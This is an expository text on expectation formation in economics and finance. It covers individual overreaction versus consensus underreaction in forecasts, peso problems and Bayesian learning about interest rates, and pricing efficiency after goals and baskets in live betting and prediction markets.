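In the model, individual overreaction is only slightly weaker when the effects of a shock last longer. With θ at 0.5, the predicted slope is −0.33 if a shock disappears almost immediately and −0.30 if it is permanent. The actual slopes range from −0.59 to +0.34, so most of the variation must come from something else. The model with a single θ explains about half of the variation in consensus slopes. Bordalo and colleagues explain most of the rest by letting θ differ between series, but this also makes the theory easier to satisfy.

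### Jumpy individuals and a sluggish average

A panel of four economists can produce both underreaction in the consensus and overreaction in individual forecasts. In this example, all four initially expect inflation of 2.0%, but it turns out to be 2.6%. Each has a private estimate, and the four estimates average exactly 2.6%. In a second, mirror-image quarter, inflation turns out to be 1.4%, and each private estimate is as far from 2.0% as before but in the opposite direction. Given how much the private estimates vary, the best weight for each economist to put on their own is 4/9. Economists with an overreaction parameter θ of 0.5 give it 1.5 times that weight, or 2/3.

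| Economist | Private estimate | Careful forecast | Overreacting forecast | Error of the overreacting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7% | 1.87% | 1.8% | +0.8 |
| B | 2.3% | 2.13% | 2.2% | +0.4 |
| C | 2.9% | 2.40% | 2.6% | 0 |
| D | 3.5% | 2.67% | 3.0% | −0.4 |
| Average | 2.6% | 2.27% | 2.4% | +0.2 |

The overreacting economists raise their average forecast by 0.4 points, and inflation turns out 0.2 points above the new average. The consensus slope is 0.2/0.4, or +0.5. The individual slope over the two quarters is the average of revision times error, −0.12, divided by the average squared revision, 0.36, which gives −1/3. Economist D has the largest effect on the individual slope because she made the largest revision and overshot.

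The consensus underreacts because each economist's forecast leaves out the three estimates she cannot see, and this affects the consensus more than her overreaction to her own estimate. If economists overreacted strongly enough, the consensus would overreact too. In this panel that happens when θ exceeds 1.25, because the weight on each private estimate then exceeds 1.

The overreacting economists are individually worse forecasters than the careful ones, with an average squared error of 0.24 against 0.20. But their consensus forecast is better, at 2.4% rather than 2.27%, because their overreaction offsets part of the caution that averaging introduces. Anyone who knew the consensus slope could do better still by adding half of the latest revision to the consensus forecast, which in this example gives exactly 2.6%.

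Individual overreaction also changes the interpretation of the slope of 1.2 for inflation. If economists put a weight of 0.45 on private information and that weight is 50% too high, the correct weight is only 0.30. Their information would then be noisier than Coibion and Gorodnichenko inferred.

Publishing the consensus does not solve the problem, even though economists can read it and learn what the others thought. When Bordalo and colleagues let the economists in their model see past consensus forecasts, the results were very similar. By the time an average appears, new shocks have hit the economy, and each economist again has only a partial view of them.

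### Noise, reputation and overconfidence

Random slips in the forecasts can make individual slopes negative, but the slips would have to be large. If every forecast contained an independent slip, slips in the old and new forecasts would both add to the variance of revisions. To produce a slope of −0.2 on their own, slips would have to account for 40% of that variance. That seems too much for professionals who mostly copy figures from a spreadsheet, though it is more plausible if slips include passing moods and hunches.

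To check whether typing mistakes explained the negative slopes, Bordalo and colleagues compared revisions to forecasts for one quarter with errors in forecasts for a different quarter. A typing mistake in one figure doesn't affect the other, and the slopes were still clearly negative. However, the check doesn't rule out a hunch that raises all of an economist's forecasts at once. Her forecasts would still have moved further than the news warranted, but not for the reason in the diagnostic model.

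Economists may also publish forecasts that differ from what they believe. If they smoothed their forecasts to look consistent, as Nordhaus and Durlauf suspected, the individual slopes should be positive. The slopes should also be positive if economists stayed close to the consensus, because they would hold back their private information. A wish to stand out would make the slopes negative. If only the most accurate forecaster wins attention, an economist gains little by agreeing with 39 others, so she may exaggerate whatever sets her forecast apart.

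If forecasters exaggerate for the sake of their reputations, they should do so more often in Blue Chip, which names them, than in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters. Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction in both surveys. Anonymity is an imperfect safeguard against such exaggeration, since a bank's economist may send the survey the figure the bank has already published. But overreaction also appears where nobody has a reputation to protect, as in the online experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues.

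Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, disputes that individuals overreact. He studied individual forecasts of inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth, and found that people anchor their forecasts to their previous ones and adjust gradually to new information. Like Bordalo and colleagues, he rejects the sticky and noisy information models for individuals, but for nearly the opposite reason. The findings depend heavily on what each study uses to predict revisions or errors. Fuhrer finds that economists whose last forecast was above the consensus tend to revise downwards.

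That movement isn't necessarily a mistake, because the published average contains other people's information. An economist who learns that most of her colleagues expect lower inflation has received news. When Bordalo and colleagues controlled for each economist's distance from the last consensus, the slope on the economist's own revision stayed negative and often became more negative. Economists can therefore move back towards the consensus and also overreact to their own latest information.

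Overconfidence is harder to rule out. In the four-economist panel, economists could give their private estimates a weight of 2/3 because of diagnostic expectations or because they think the estimates are more accurate than they are. Broer and Kohlhas found individual overreaction in forecasts of GDP and inflation and favoured overconfidence as the explanation, the same assumption that Daniel and colleagues made about investors. Overconfidence in private estimates cannot by itself make the consensus overshoot, because even someone who thinks her estimate is perfect will give it a weight of at most 1. Diagnostic expectations can, and the consensus forecasts of federal government spending and of companies' long-term growth did overshoot. The evidence on spending is weak, because the slope of −0.43 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

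### Too little at first, too much later

The regression treats every quarter alike, whether a shock has just hit or is a year old. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, by Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, instead tracks how forecasts respond over time to the main shocks behind booms and recessions, and finds that expectations underreact at first and overshoot later.

Noisy information alone would produce the underreaction but not the overshooting. Suppose a shock raises inflation by one percentage point, and 30% of the remaining effect disappears each quarter. Every quarter, economists on average close 45% of the gap between their estimate of the effect and the truth, then forecast the next quarter. The table compares economists who know how fast the effect fades with economists who think only 10% disappears each quarter.

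| Quarters after the shock | Actual effect on inflation | Forecast, correct rate of fading | Forecast, fading too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Economists who know how quickly the effect of news fades make forecasts that are too low in every quarter. Those who don't know make forecasts that are too low in the first quarter, nearly right in the second and too high from the third onward. Share prices followed the same sequence as this second group's forecasts, with momentum first and reversal later, but over a longer period.

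Angeletos and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours scattered, noisy information together with over-extrapolation, which means expecting the effects of a shock to last longer than they do. They find little support for theories in which people expect effects to fade too soon. In the simple diagnostic formula, exaggeration disappears once the news stops, so the formula fits this timing less well unless people compare the present with the more distant past. The 2025 experiment by Duffy and colleagues also favoured misjudged persistence.

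In *Asymmetric Attention* (2021), Alexandre Kohlhas and Ansgar Walther found that consensus forecasts of output growth underreacted to new information by the revision test, yet were too high after strong growth and too low after weak growth. They show that this can happen when rational people have limited attention and spend more of it on indicators that rise and fall with the economy. For example, new orders rise in a boom while spare capacity shrinks. An economist who follows orders closely and capacity loosely will notice most of what is driving growth but miss some of what will slow it. Her forecast will be too high after a strong quarter, even though she responds cautiously to each piece of news because her information is imperfect.

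On this account the apparent extrapolation isn't a psychological error, and better information about the neglected indicators would correct it. If Angeletos and colleagues are right, better information would correct the slow initial reaction but not the later overshoot. On both accounts, a forecast can fail the tests for underreaction and overreaction at the same time.

### Slopes that change over time

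A single slope estimated over half a century is meaningful only if economists responded to news in much the same way throughout. Frydman and Stillwagon point out that the standard prediction also assumes that one unchanging process drives inflation, but inflation behaved very differently in the 1970s and the 2000s.

The noisy-information model implies that slopes should vary. In the four-economist panel, the best weight on a private estimate is 4/9 and the slope for careful economists is 1.25. If inflation surprises became twice as large while private estimates stayed as noisy, the best weight would rise to 0.76 and the slope would fall to 0.31. Coibion and Gorodnichenko did find that the consensus adjusted faster in recessions, when there is more to learn and more reason to pay attention.

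A regression gives most weight to quarters with large revisions. If this example had equal numbers of calm and turbulent quarters, the overall slope would be 0.39, much closer to the turbulent value. A researcher who relied on that slope would advise adding 39% to each consensus revision, when the right addition in a calm quarter is 125%. When the process changes, economists need time to discover it. Until they do, even careful ones will make a run of errors in the same direction, which can look like bias in hindsight.

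## Peso devaluation and interest-rate forecasts: errors that careful learners also make

Forecasts can miss in the same direction for years, and so look biased, even when the forecasters are careful. They may have rightly allowed for a rare event that took a long time to happen, or they may still have been learning how the economy works. The Mexican peso is the standard example of the first case.

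### A devaluation that took years to arrive

By the mid-1970s Mexico had kept the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than twenty years, yet Mexican banks paid much more interest on deposits than American banks. According to the encyclopedia article *Peso problem*, the economist Milton Friedman reasoned that savers wanted the extra interest because they feared a devaluation. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell 46%.

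Fear of a devaluation lowered the forward price of the peso, which is the price agreed today for exchanging pesos on a later date. A bank that agrees to buy pesos next month can protect itself by borrowing pesos now, changing them into dollars and depositing the dollars. It pays the higher Mexican interest rate and earns the lower American one, so it offers a forward price below today's price by roughly the difference. For years the forward price implied a fall that did not come, and anyone who read it as a forecast would have concluded that traders kept making the same mistake.

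Suppose a currency is worth 100 and has a 3% chance each month of falling by 45%. Otherwise it stays at 100. The average outcome is 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 55, or 98.65, so a fair forward price is 1.35% below today's price.

| Next month | Chance | Value of the currency | Error of the forward price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devaluation | 97% | 100 | +1.35 |
| Devaluation | 3% | 55 | −43.65 |

With a 3% chance of devaluation each month, the forecast errors average zero when weighted by probability. But there is a 48% chance (0.97^24) that two years pass without a devaluation, and a researcher with only those two years of data would find 24 monthly errors in the same direction. The errors would be statistically significant, because the test estimates their variability from a sample that lacks the only large error.

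Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, objected that the standard tests are not always valid when there is a small chance of a large change. The forward price can even imply the wrong direction of change in most months. If the currency in the example rose by 0.5% in every month without a devaluation, the fair forward price would still be about 0.9% below today's price. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* derives both errors that look predictable and forecasts of the wrong direction from a model in which traders make no mistakes.

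The peso-problem explanation is easy to abuse, because it is hard to estimate the chance of a rare event from a short record. The probability of two years without a devaluation is 79% if the monthly chance of one is 1%, 48% if it is 3% and 8% if it is 10%. Traders who allowed for a 3% chance when the true chance was 1% would have been too fearful, but this would be hard to detect from the record. Anyone who attributes a run of errors to a peso problem therefore needs separate evidence that people feared the event and had good reason to.

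Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, looked for evidence in American interest rates that investors feared a policy change. The Federal Reserve targeted interest rates in the 1970s, then let them fluctuate widely from 1979. Lewis used returns on dollar deposits outside the United States to estimate how likely investors thought it was that the Federal Reserve would go back to its old policy. The estimates were plausible, and the data did not reject the model. This support is modest because the estimates came from the same market whose errors they were meant to explain. However, the Federal Reserve did abandon the 1979 policy in 1982.

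### Learning an unknown growth rate

The traders in the example know the odds of a devaluation. Real investors have to estimate most of what matters to them from a limited history, and their estimates will often be wrong for a while.

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of £5 next year. If investors require a return of 10% a year and expect dividends to grow at a rate g, the share is worth £5 / (10% − g). The true growth rate is 5%, but nobody knows this. The last column shows the annual return shareholders earn while investors' estimate of g stays the same.

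| Investors' estimate of growth | Price | Dividend as a share of price | Actual yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £83 | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | £100 | 5% | 10% |
| 6% | £125 | 4% | 9% |

When investors underestimate growth, the share's price is low relative to its dividend, and it then earns an unusually high return. The return is higher still if investors correct their estimate, since an increase from 4% to 5% raises the price by 20%. A researcher would find that high dividend yields predict high returns, and that prices are surprisingly volatile, because small changes in estimated growth move them a lot. Timmermann (1993), in *How Learning in Financial Markets Generates Excess Volatility and Predictability*, used simulations to show that learning may help explain both findings. Timmermann (1996), in *Excess Volatility and Predictability of Stock Prices in Autoregressive Dividend Models*,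 found that one kind of learning produced substantial excess volatility even in very large samples.

Lewellen and Shanken's *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* explains why investors could not profit by buying whenever the dividend yield was high. At £83 the share yields 6%, so investors who expect 4% growth expect exactly the 10% return they require. Only someone who knows that growth will be 5% can see that the share is cheap, and the researcher knows this from dividends paid later. Investors, in the paper's words, "can neither perceive nor exploit" the pattern.

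Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016), in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, found that investors who learn from past prices instead of dividends can produce momentum followed by a return towards normal prices, the same sequence as in the behavioural models. Their model departs only slightly from rational expectations, though it passed a formal test of its overall fit only when they left out part of the evidence.

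### Investors who do not know whether conditions have changed

Uncertainty about whether conditions have changed can produce what looks like overreaction or underreaction. Suppose a company has earned an average of £10 a share, and there is a 20% chance that a new product has raised its average to £14. A strong report is three times as likely if the product has succeeded. After a strong report, the odds of success rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and the right forecast rises from £10.80 to £11.71.

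If the product has succeeded, this forecast is £2.29 too low and will tend to rise as more reports arrive. If it has failed, the forecast is £1.71 too high and will tend to fall. Weighted by their probabilities, 43% and 57%, the errors cancel. But a researcher will find drift in a period when many such changes were real and reversal in a period when few were, although investors reasoned correctly in both.

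Brav and Heaton (2002), in *Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies*, compared theories of investor irrationality, in which investors misuse what they know, with this kind of explanation, in which they use it properly but do not know how the economy is structured. They found the two so similar in their mathematics and predictions that they are hard to tell apart. The investors in Barberis and colleagues' earnings model, for example, try to judge which of two regimes they are in, as careful learners do, but neither regime exists.

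Brav and Heaton point out that even a pattern caused by irrational investors may disappear once rational traders, and the clients whose money they manage, have learned enough about it. The fading of momentum and earnings drift in large American shares is therefore compatible with both irrational investing and rational learning.

### Four decades of interest-rate forecasts

The interest rate on three-month loans to the American government fell from above 14% in the early 1980s to nearly zero after 2008. The professional forecasters surveyed each quarter expected it to stop falling much sooner than it did. From 1981 to 2019, their average forecast was 0.18 percentage points too high one quarter ahead and 0.70 points too high four quarters ahead. When the Federal Reserve cut rates, as in 1985–1987, 1991–1993 and 2001–2003, forecasters kept predicting a rebound. When it raised rates, forecasters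 expected them to rise more slowly than they did.

*Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) argues that a careful forecaster could have made much the same errors. Noisy private information seems an unlikely cause, because professionals can look up the exact current interest rate. Averaging does not explain the errors either, because individual forecasters' four-quarter forecasts were 0.68 points too high, almost the same as the consensus.

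In one model, the interest rate is the sum of a long-run level, which shifts permanently by small random amounts, and a temporary part that fades. Forecasters see only the total. Suppose the rate is 4% and a forecaster thinks the long-run level is 6%. If 76% of a temporary gap remains after each quarter, about a third remains after a year, so the right forecast for a year from now is 5.3%. If 95% remains after each quarter, the right forecast is 4.4%. If the long-run level has fallen to 4%, the right forecast is 4%.

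In the model, forecasters understand this structure but do not know how quickly temporary gaps fade or how much of each surprise is permanent. They start in 1951 with a range of beliefs and apply Bayes' rule to each new interest rate. Under the beliefs that fit best, about 76% of a temporary gap remains after a quarter, and permanent shifts account for about 9% of the variance of surprises. These forecasters therefore expect most changes in interest rates to fade within a year or two.

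That was a reasonable belief in 1951. The United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history, and the yield on British government bonds that never mature had not exceeded 6% since records began in 1727. The later rise and fall of interest rates had no precedent.

The table compares the real forecasts with the model's, using data from 1981 to 2019 for the first three rows and from 1961 to 2019 for the last.

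| Measure | Value with a known model | Actual | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, four quarters ahead (percentage points) | 0 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| Slope of one error on the previous error, one quarter ahead | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Error-on-revision slope, three quarters ahead | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Change in the ten-year yield for each point predicted | 1 | −2.75 | −2.55 |

The last row concerns bonds. If a ten-year yield is the average of expected short-term rates plus a constant, an unusually large gap between long and short rates means that investors expect short rates to rise. The long yield should then rise too, as today's low rates drop out of the average. Instead, it tended to fall. In the model, this happens because investors expect low short rates to rebound, and when rates rise less than expected, they lower their estimate of the long-run level.

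The fit is good, but Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced these measures, including the ones for bonds. They adjusted four numbers to match about thirty coefficients, so the model could still have fit poorly, though many of the coefficients reflect the same few episodes. Starting from much vaguer beliefs barely changed the average size of the forecast errors, so the forecasters would have gained little by trusting history less, but it made the model match bond yields much worse.

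The same method can produce overreaction. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, was too pessimistic about growth in the late 1990s and too optimistic after the 2008 financial crisis. The error-on-revision slope for its growth forecasts five years ahead was −1.46, and a learning model produced a slope of −1.22. The model matched other results less well. Its forecasts two years ahead were too high by 1.65 points on average, while the Office's were too high by 0.27.

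### Why learning takes so long

To see what determines the direction of the errors, Farmer and colleagues simulated interest rates whose true persistence they knew. The simulated forecasters all used Bayes' rule correctly but started with one of three sets of beliefs, and each set was tested on 500 histories as long as the real one. When the forecasters began by expecting too little persistence, the error-on-revision slope three quarters ahead averaged 0.41, which looks like underreaction. When they expected too much, it averaged −0.53, which looks like overreaction. When their initial beliefs were centred on the truth, it averaged 0.01.

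Forecasters who initially assumed too little persistence were still far from the truth after almost seventy years. Quarterly changes in interest rates provide little information about where rates will settle. A long rise can mean either that temporary gaps from the long-run level fade slowly or that the long-run level itself moves a lot, and it is hard to tell which.

A forecaster who updates correctly can still fail tests based on the martingale property. She passes them on average over all the histories she thought possible, but only one history happens, and if she rightly thought it unlikely, she can fail for decades. During that time, she never knows which way her next error will go.

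### Telling learning from bias

Laboratory experiments most clearly separate the errors that come with learning from other errors, because the experimenter can tell participants how the data are generated. Massey and Wu's participants knew the exact chance that the red bag had been swapped for a blue one, and still reacted too much in some settings and too little in others. Ignorance of the process can't explain these errors, though distrust of the instructions could explain part of them. The experiments show that people make errors beyond those that learning requires, but not how much each kind contributes to professional forecasters' errors.

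Evidence of bias is also stronger when it comes from many independent events. A currency with a 3% monthly chance of devaluation has a 48% chance of going two years without one, but twenty unrelated currencies with the same risk would all do so only about once in two million tries. By this standard, the interest-rate record is weak evidence of bias, because its more than 150 quarterly surveys cover only one long decline.

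The learning account is least convincing where the same situation recurs often. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters should learn quickly when a variable is not very persistent or repeats a regular pattern, as the weather does. Thousands of companies report earnings every quarter, so investors could have estimated the link between one earnings surprise and the next from a few years of reports. Yet share prices drifted after earnings announcements for decades. Slow learning about earnings explains this drift poorly, though learning to trade on it may have helped end it.

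The model also omits information that real forecasters use. From 2012 to 2015 the Federal Reserve said it would keep its interest rate near zero. Professionals adjusted their forecasts, but the model's forecasters, who see only past rates, kept predicting increases. The model also does not explain why individual economists overreact when forecasting many other series, and Farmer and colleagues suggest that diagnostic expectations could be added to account for this.

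Another test is whether a rule chosen from past data keeps working in later data. If errors come only from learning, a forecaster should not be able to find a correction in advance. Farmer and colleagues cite work by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its forecasts of new data worse, although revisions predict errors in hindsight. This supports the learning account, but Jegadeesh and Titman's momentum strategy is evidence against it, because it earned about as much in new data from 1990 to 1997 as it had before.

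Profits in new data can still mislead when losses are rare and large. In the currency example, a trader who bought forward every month would have gained 1.35 a month for years, then lost 43.65 in the month of the devaluation. A long run of profits is therefore convincing only if the period includes some of the events that the other side of the trade feared, or if the profits come from many bets that could not all lose together.

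## Live betting and prediction markets

Sports matches provide thousands of bets that can't all lose together. On a betting exchange or prediction market, people trade these bets with each other, often during the match. A typical contract pays $1 if a named team wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. The price only approximates the probability because traders pay fees, dislike risk and disagree with one another.

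Contracts on live games avoid most of the problems that make share prices hard to judge. A goal or a basket happens at a known second, and everybody watching learns of it at nearly the same time. The contract pays out within hours, so the fair return hardly matters. Researchers can also estimate a fair probability from past games. For example, if teams leading by five points with ten minutes left have won 75% of the time, a contract that pays $1 if such a team wins is probably underpriced at 65 cents, provided nothing else about the game is unusual.

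### Prices after a goal

Gil and Levitt (2007), in *Testing the Efficiency of Markets in the 2002 World Cup*, studied 50 football matches using trades on Intrade, a prediction market. They compared prices in the 15 minutes on either side of each goal with the average price shortly before it. A goal raised the scoring team's price by 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and the price was even higher 10 to 15 minutes later. Someone who bought one to three minutes after each goal and sold 13 to 15 minutes after it would have gained about 4%, or 2.4% after costs.

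The evidence is limited because there was little trading. The average contract traded 63 times in total, and nobody traded in about two-thirds of match minutes. Some traders acted as market makers, offering to buy and sell the same contract at slightly different prices. They lost money overall, and about 30% of their losses came in the minute of a goal and the minute before, when quicker traders accepted offers that the market makers had not yet withdrawn.

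Reade and Croxson, in an early version of *Information and Efficiency*, objected that even a correct price can drift after a goal. Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, give the example of a team that leads 1–0 after 30 minutes of a match in which the teams would normally score 1.0 and 0.7 goals over the whole match. The leading team's chance of winning is 78%. By the same method, it rises to 80% after another 15 minutes without a goal.

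As with the candidate who avoids a gaffe, sharp falls should balance such rises on average, here in matches where the opponent equalizes. Gil and Levitt included matches with later goals, so the objection doesn't refute their result. But they left out minutes without a trade and gave more weight to minutes with heavy trading, so their average may overrepresent some kinds of match.

Reade and Croxson (2014) removed the problem by looking at goals scored just before half-time. Play then stops for about fifteen minutes, so a correct price should jump after the goal and stay still until the second half. They found that prices in 53 such matches on Betfair, a British betting exchange, adjusted quickly and fully, with no drift during the break. However, a price that jumped to the wrong level and stayed there throughout half-time would also pass this test. Bettors may also find it easier to judge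 a goal at half-time, when they have nothing new to follow, than during play.

### Expected goals and surprising goals

Choi and Hui suspected that the error depends on how surprising a goal is. They studied the first goal in 2,017 international and European club matches on Betfair from 2006 to 2011, leaving out penalties. Their measure of surprise, s, is the other team's chance of winning minus the scoring team's, based on prices one minute before the goal. It is negative when the favourite scores and positive when the underdog does.

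They then compared prices two minutes after the goal with the results of the matches. The best-fitting equation was

log odds of winning = log odds implied by the price + 0.157 − 0.385 × s

If prices were right, the last two terms would be zero. The table applies the equation to three imaginary goals.

| Scoring team | s | Price after the goal | Chance of winning, from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
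| Strong favourite | −0.5 | 85 cents | 89% |
| Equal of its opponent | 0 | 70 cents | 73% |
| Clear underdog | +0.6 | 40 cents | 38% |

Bettors underreacted to most goals and overreacted only when s, the measure of how surprising a goal was, exceeded about 0.41. The errors shrank quickly and were no longer statistically significant after five minutes. Backing the scoring team after ordinary goals and betting against it after very surprising ones would have returned 2.79% after commission for bets placed two minutes after the goal, but a statistically insignificant 0.82% for bets placed at six minutes.

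The evidence for overreaction is weaker than the evidence for underreaction. Few goals are that surprising, and a simple comparison of expected and actual wins after them showed no significant difference. A more detailed model did show significant overreaction, but it assumed a linear relationship between error and surprise, so its estimate for these rare goals depends partly on the many ordinary ones.

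Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022), in *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about surprising goals. Using Betfair prices for 1,004 English Premier League matches, they regressed the forecast error (the result, coded 1 or 0, minus the price) on the price. After a home team scored first, the price of a home win was wrong for at least five minutes, and the same was true for away teams. Bettors overreacted to a first goal by a favourite, especially early in the match, and underreacted to one by an underdog, especially late.

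Part of the disagreement may come from pricing errors that existed before the goal. Angelini and colleagues found that underdogs were already too cheap at kick-off, whereas Choi and Hui found no significant error in pre-match prices. Suppose an underdog costs 10 cents when its true chance is 14%, and 40 cents after a goal that raises its true chance to 44%. The new price is still too low, even though bettors raised it by the right amount. This can't be the whole explanation, because Angelini and colleagues found that the underpricing tended to grow when an underdog scored late. The two studies found different results on the same exchange, so the safest conclusion is that errors after goals were small and mostly gone within minutes, and that the effect of surprise is still uncertain.

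### A fair probability for every minute of a basketball game

Basketball teams score dozens of times a game, which gives researchers far more news to study than football does. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, matched play-by-play records of 1,438 American professional games with prices from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The games ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and produced 409,512 readings, one per contract per minute. They measured the price as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell.

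The researchers compared each price with a benchmark, a statistical estimate of the team's chance of winning. The benchmark uses the last price before the game, the score, the time left, recent scoring and which team is at home, but not the live price. They split the games into five groups and estimated the benchmark for each group from the other four, so no game's result influenced its own benchmark.

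Their model of how prices move is

price change = λ × benchmark change + ρ × previous mispricing + unpredictable remainder

The previous mispricing is the price minus the benchmark a minute earlier. Like k in the first section, λ (lambda) is 1 if bettors respond to news by the right amount and below 1 if they underreact. If bettors gradually correct their mistakes, ρ (rho) is negative.

Prices moved in the right direction, rising by an average of 3.7 cents when the team made a three-point shot and 4.5 cents when it took the lead. But λ was 0.64, so when the benchmark rose by ten percentage points in a minute, the price rose by only 6.4 cents in that minute. The estimate of ρ was about −0.08, so bettors closed about 8% of the previous gap each minute.

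The researchers also checked whether prices later made up the missing part of the response. They defined the gap as the benchmark change minus the price change in the same minute. The table shows what followed a ten-point gap. The last column is the approximate difference between the other two, which come from slightly different samples.

| Minutes later | Further price change | Further price change minus benchmark change | Benchmark's own change |
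|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +3.8 | −2.3 |
| 5 | +2.0 | +4.6 | −2.6 |
| 15 | +2.4 | +4.8 | −2.5 |

Angelini and De Angelis emphasize the middle column, which removes the effect of later news. By that measure, nearly half the gap had closed after fifteen minutes.

### How a faulty benchmark can look like underreaction

The last column of the table gives reason to doubt the benchmark. Known information should not predict changes in a fair probability, yet the benchmark tended to fall back by about 2.5 points after a ten-point gap. This movement towards the price accounted for roughly half of the narrowing of the gap, which suggests that some of the original gap was an error in the benchmark and that bettors were right not to follow it.

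Random errors in the benchmark would lower the estimate of λ even if bettors made no mistakes. Suppose prices always move by the right amount, typically four points, and the benchmark moves by the same amount plus an unrelated error of typically three points. The regression would then estimate λ as 4² / (4² + 3²) = 0.64 instead of 1.

Benchmark errors can also create false drift. Suppose the true chance and the price both stay at 50%, but the benchmark mistakenly jumps to 53% and returns to 50% a minute later. The three-point gap closes, so the price appears to catch up even though it never moved. The second column of the table is safer evidence because an error in a benchmark that bettors never see can't move the price.

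That column still shows drift, so some of the underreaction appears to be real. As a rough estimate, if the benchmark's errors are random and bettors finish adjusting within fifteen minutes, an estimated response of 0.64 and a later price change of 24% of the gap would fit a true immediate response of about 0.76. The delay may also be shorter than it looks. More than half of the fifteen-minute drift came in the first minute. Prices were read once a minute, so the response to a basket scored just before a reading would look slow even if bettors needed only a few seconds.

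Angelini and De Angelis tested their result with five versions of the benchmark, which gave λ between 0.64 and 0.70, and with only the most active and reliable quotes, which gave 0.66. These checks make out-of-date quotes an unlikely explanation. They are less reassuring about the benchmark, because every version relies on the score and the clock, and none includes injuries or which players are on the court. The benchmark predicted results about as accurately as the live price did, but a temporary error of two points would barely affect that comparison.

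λ was 0.64 even in the first quarter, although Augenblick and colleagues had found that prices moved too much early in matches when they tested the signal-strength rule on sports bets. Early baskets change the true chance of winning only slightly, so errors in the benchmark are probably larger relative to those changes and lower the estimate of λ more. In close games with under five minutes left, λ fell to 0.51. Baskets change the true chance of winning a lot at that stage, so stronger underreaction fits the signal-strength rule.

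Studies can avoid the benchmark by using news that could easily have gone the other way. According to Angelini and De Angelis, Gauriot and Page did this in a 2026 study of binary options, contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. They found that prices mostly adjusted quickly but briefly underreacted to large shocks. This result fits a small, short delay in basketball better than it fits bettors missing a third of the news.

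### Eye-catching plays, thin trading and costs

Angelini and De Angelis then examined when the shortfall is largest. They rated each minute for salience, based on conspicuous events such as three-point shots, lead changes and scoring runs. They also rated how thin the market was, based on the gap between buying and selling prices, recent trading and the number of open contracts. The table uses their estimates to show how many percentage points larger or smaller the shortfall is than in an average minute when each rating is one standard deviation above or below average.

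| | Busy market | Thin market |
|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable minute | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| Eye-catching minute | −0.55 | +0.03 |

In busy basketball betting markets, prices respond more fully to eye-catching plays than to unremarkable minutes, but most of that advantage disappears in thin markets. Liquidity barely affects the response to unremarkable minutes. The researchers' explanation is that conspicuous plays help bettors notice news, but prices can't adjust fully unless enough people are willing to trade. Attention also speeds up the response to company news in the share market, where studies found that distraction delayed price adjustment for weeks. In basketball, the difference is about half a percentage point.

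Choi and Hui, by contrast, found that errors after football goals were no smaller in matches with more betting. All their matches were heavily traded, with about £1.5 million of bets each during play, so even the quietest may have had enough traders. People who post offers in a thin market also risk losses like those of Intrade's market makers, so they have a reason to post fewer offers or leave a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Betfair reduces this risk by suspending trading after a goal and cancelling unaccepted offers.

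The spread between those prices also explains why the drift was hard to exploit. Suppose the best offers are to buy at 59 cents and to sell at 61, a midpoint of 60. After a gap of two points or more, the midpoint moved another 0.9 cents on average in the expected direction over five minutes. A trader who bought at 61 cents could sell at 59.9, losing 1.1 cents even though the forecast was right. Using actual quotes, Angelini and De Angelis found an average loss of 0.9 cents on such trades, and 0.4 cents when they kept only the best quotes. Exchange fees would add to the loss.

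Such costs let small pricing errors persist, though traders who post their own offers and wait may still profit, as in the laboratory share market. Choi and Hui's strategy had lower costs because it held each bet until the match ended instead of selling it.

### Contracts with no fair-value model

Kalshi and Polymarket, another prediction market, also offer contracts on elections, economic statistics and AI. These events have no score from which to calculate a fair probability. A debate might justify raising a candidate's price by two cents or by ten, and there are too few similar debates to tell which. Researchers therefore can't estimate λ, but they can run other tests.

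The simplest test compares price changes with results. For the basketball games in their sample, Angelini and De Angelis regressed the result on the price 24 hours before the game and on the pre-game change since then. This is close to the error-on-revision regression, where a slope of zero corresponds to a coefficient of 1 on the price change here. The estimated coefficient was 1.29, or a slope of about +0.29, which would mean underreaction, but its standard error was 0.22, so the true value could easily be 1.

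That test used 1,421 games. With 100 independent events and price changes of similar size, the standard error would be about 0.8, too large to distinguish strong underreaction from strong overreaction. Prices of political contracts often change more over several months than a basketball price does in a day, which would reduce the standard error. But fifty state contracts on the same presidential election provide much less information than fifty independent events, because one polling error can affect them all.

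Researchers can also imitate the half-time test with news that arrives when little else is happening. For example, a government releases its inflation figures at a fixed minute, and they affect the chance of an interest-rate cut some weeks later. If prices on average keep moving in the same direction during the next hour, bettors underreacted to the release. Researchers have to include every release, even those quickly followed by other news, to avoid the mistake of studying only matches without a second goal.

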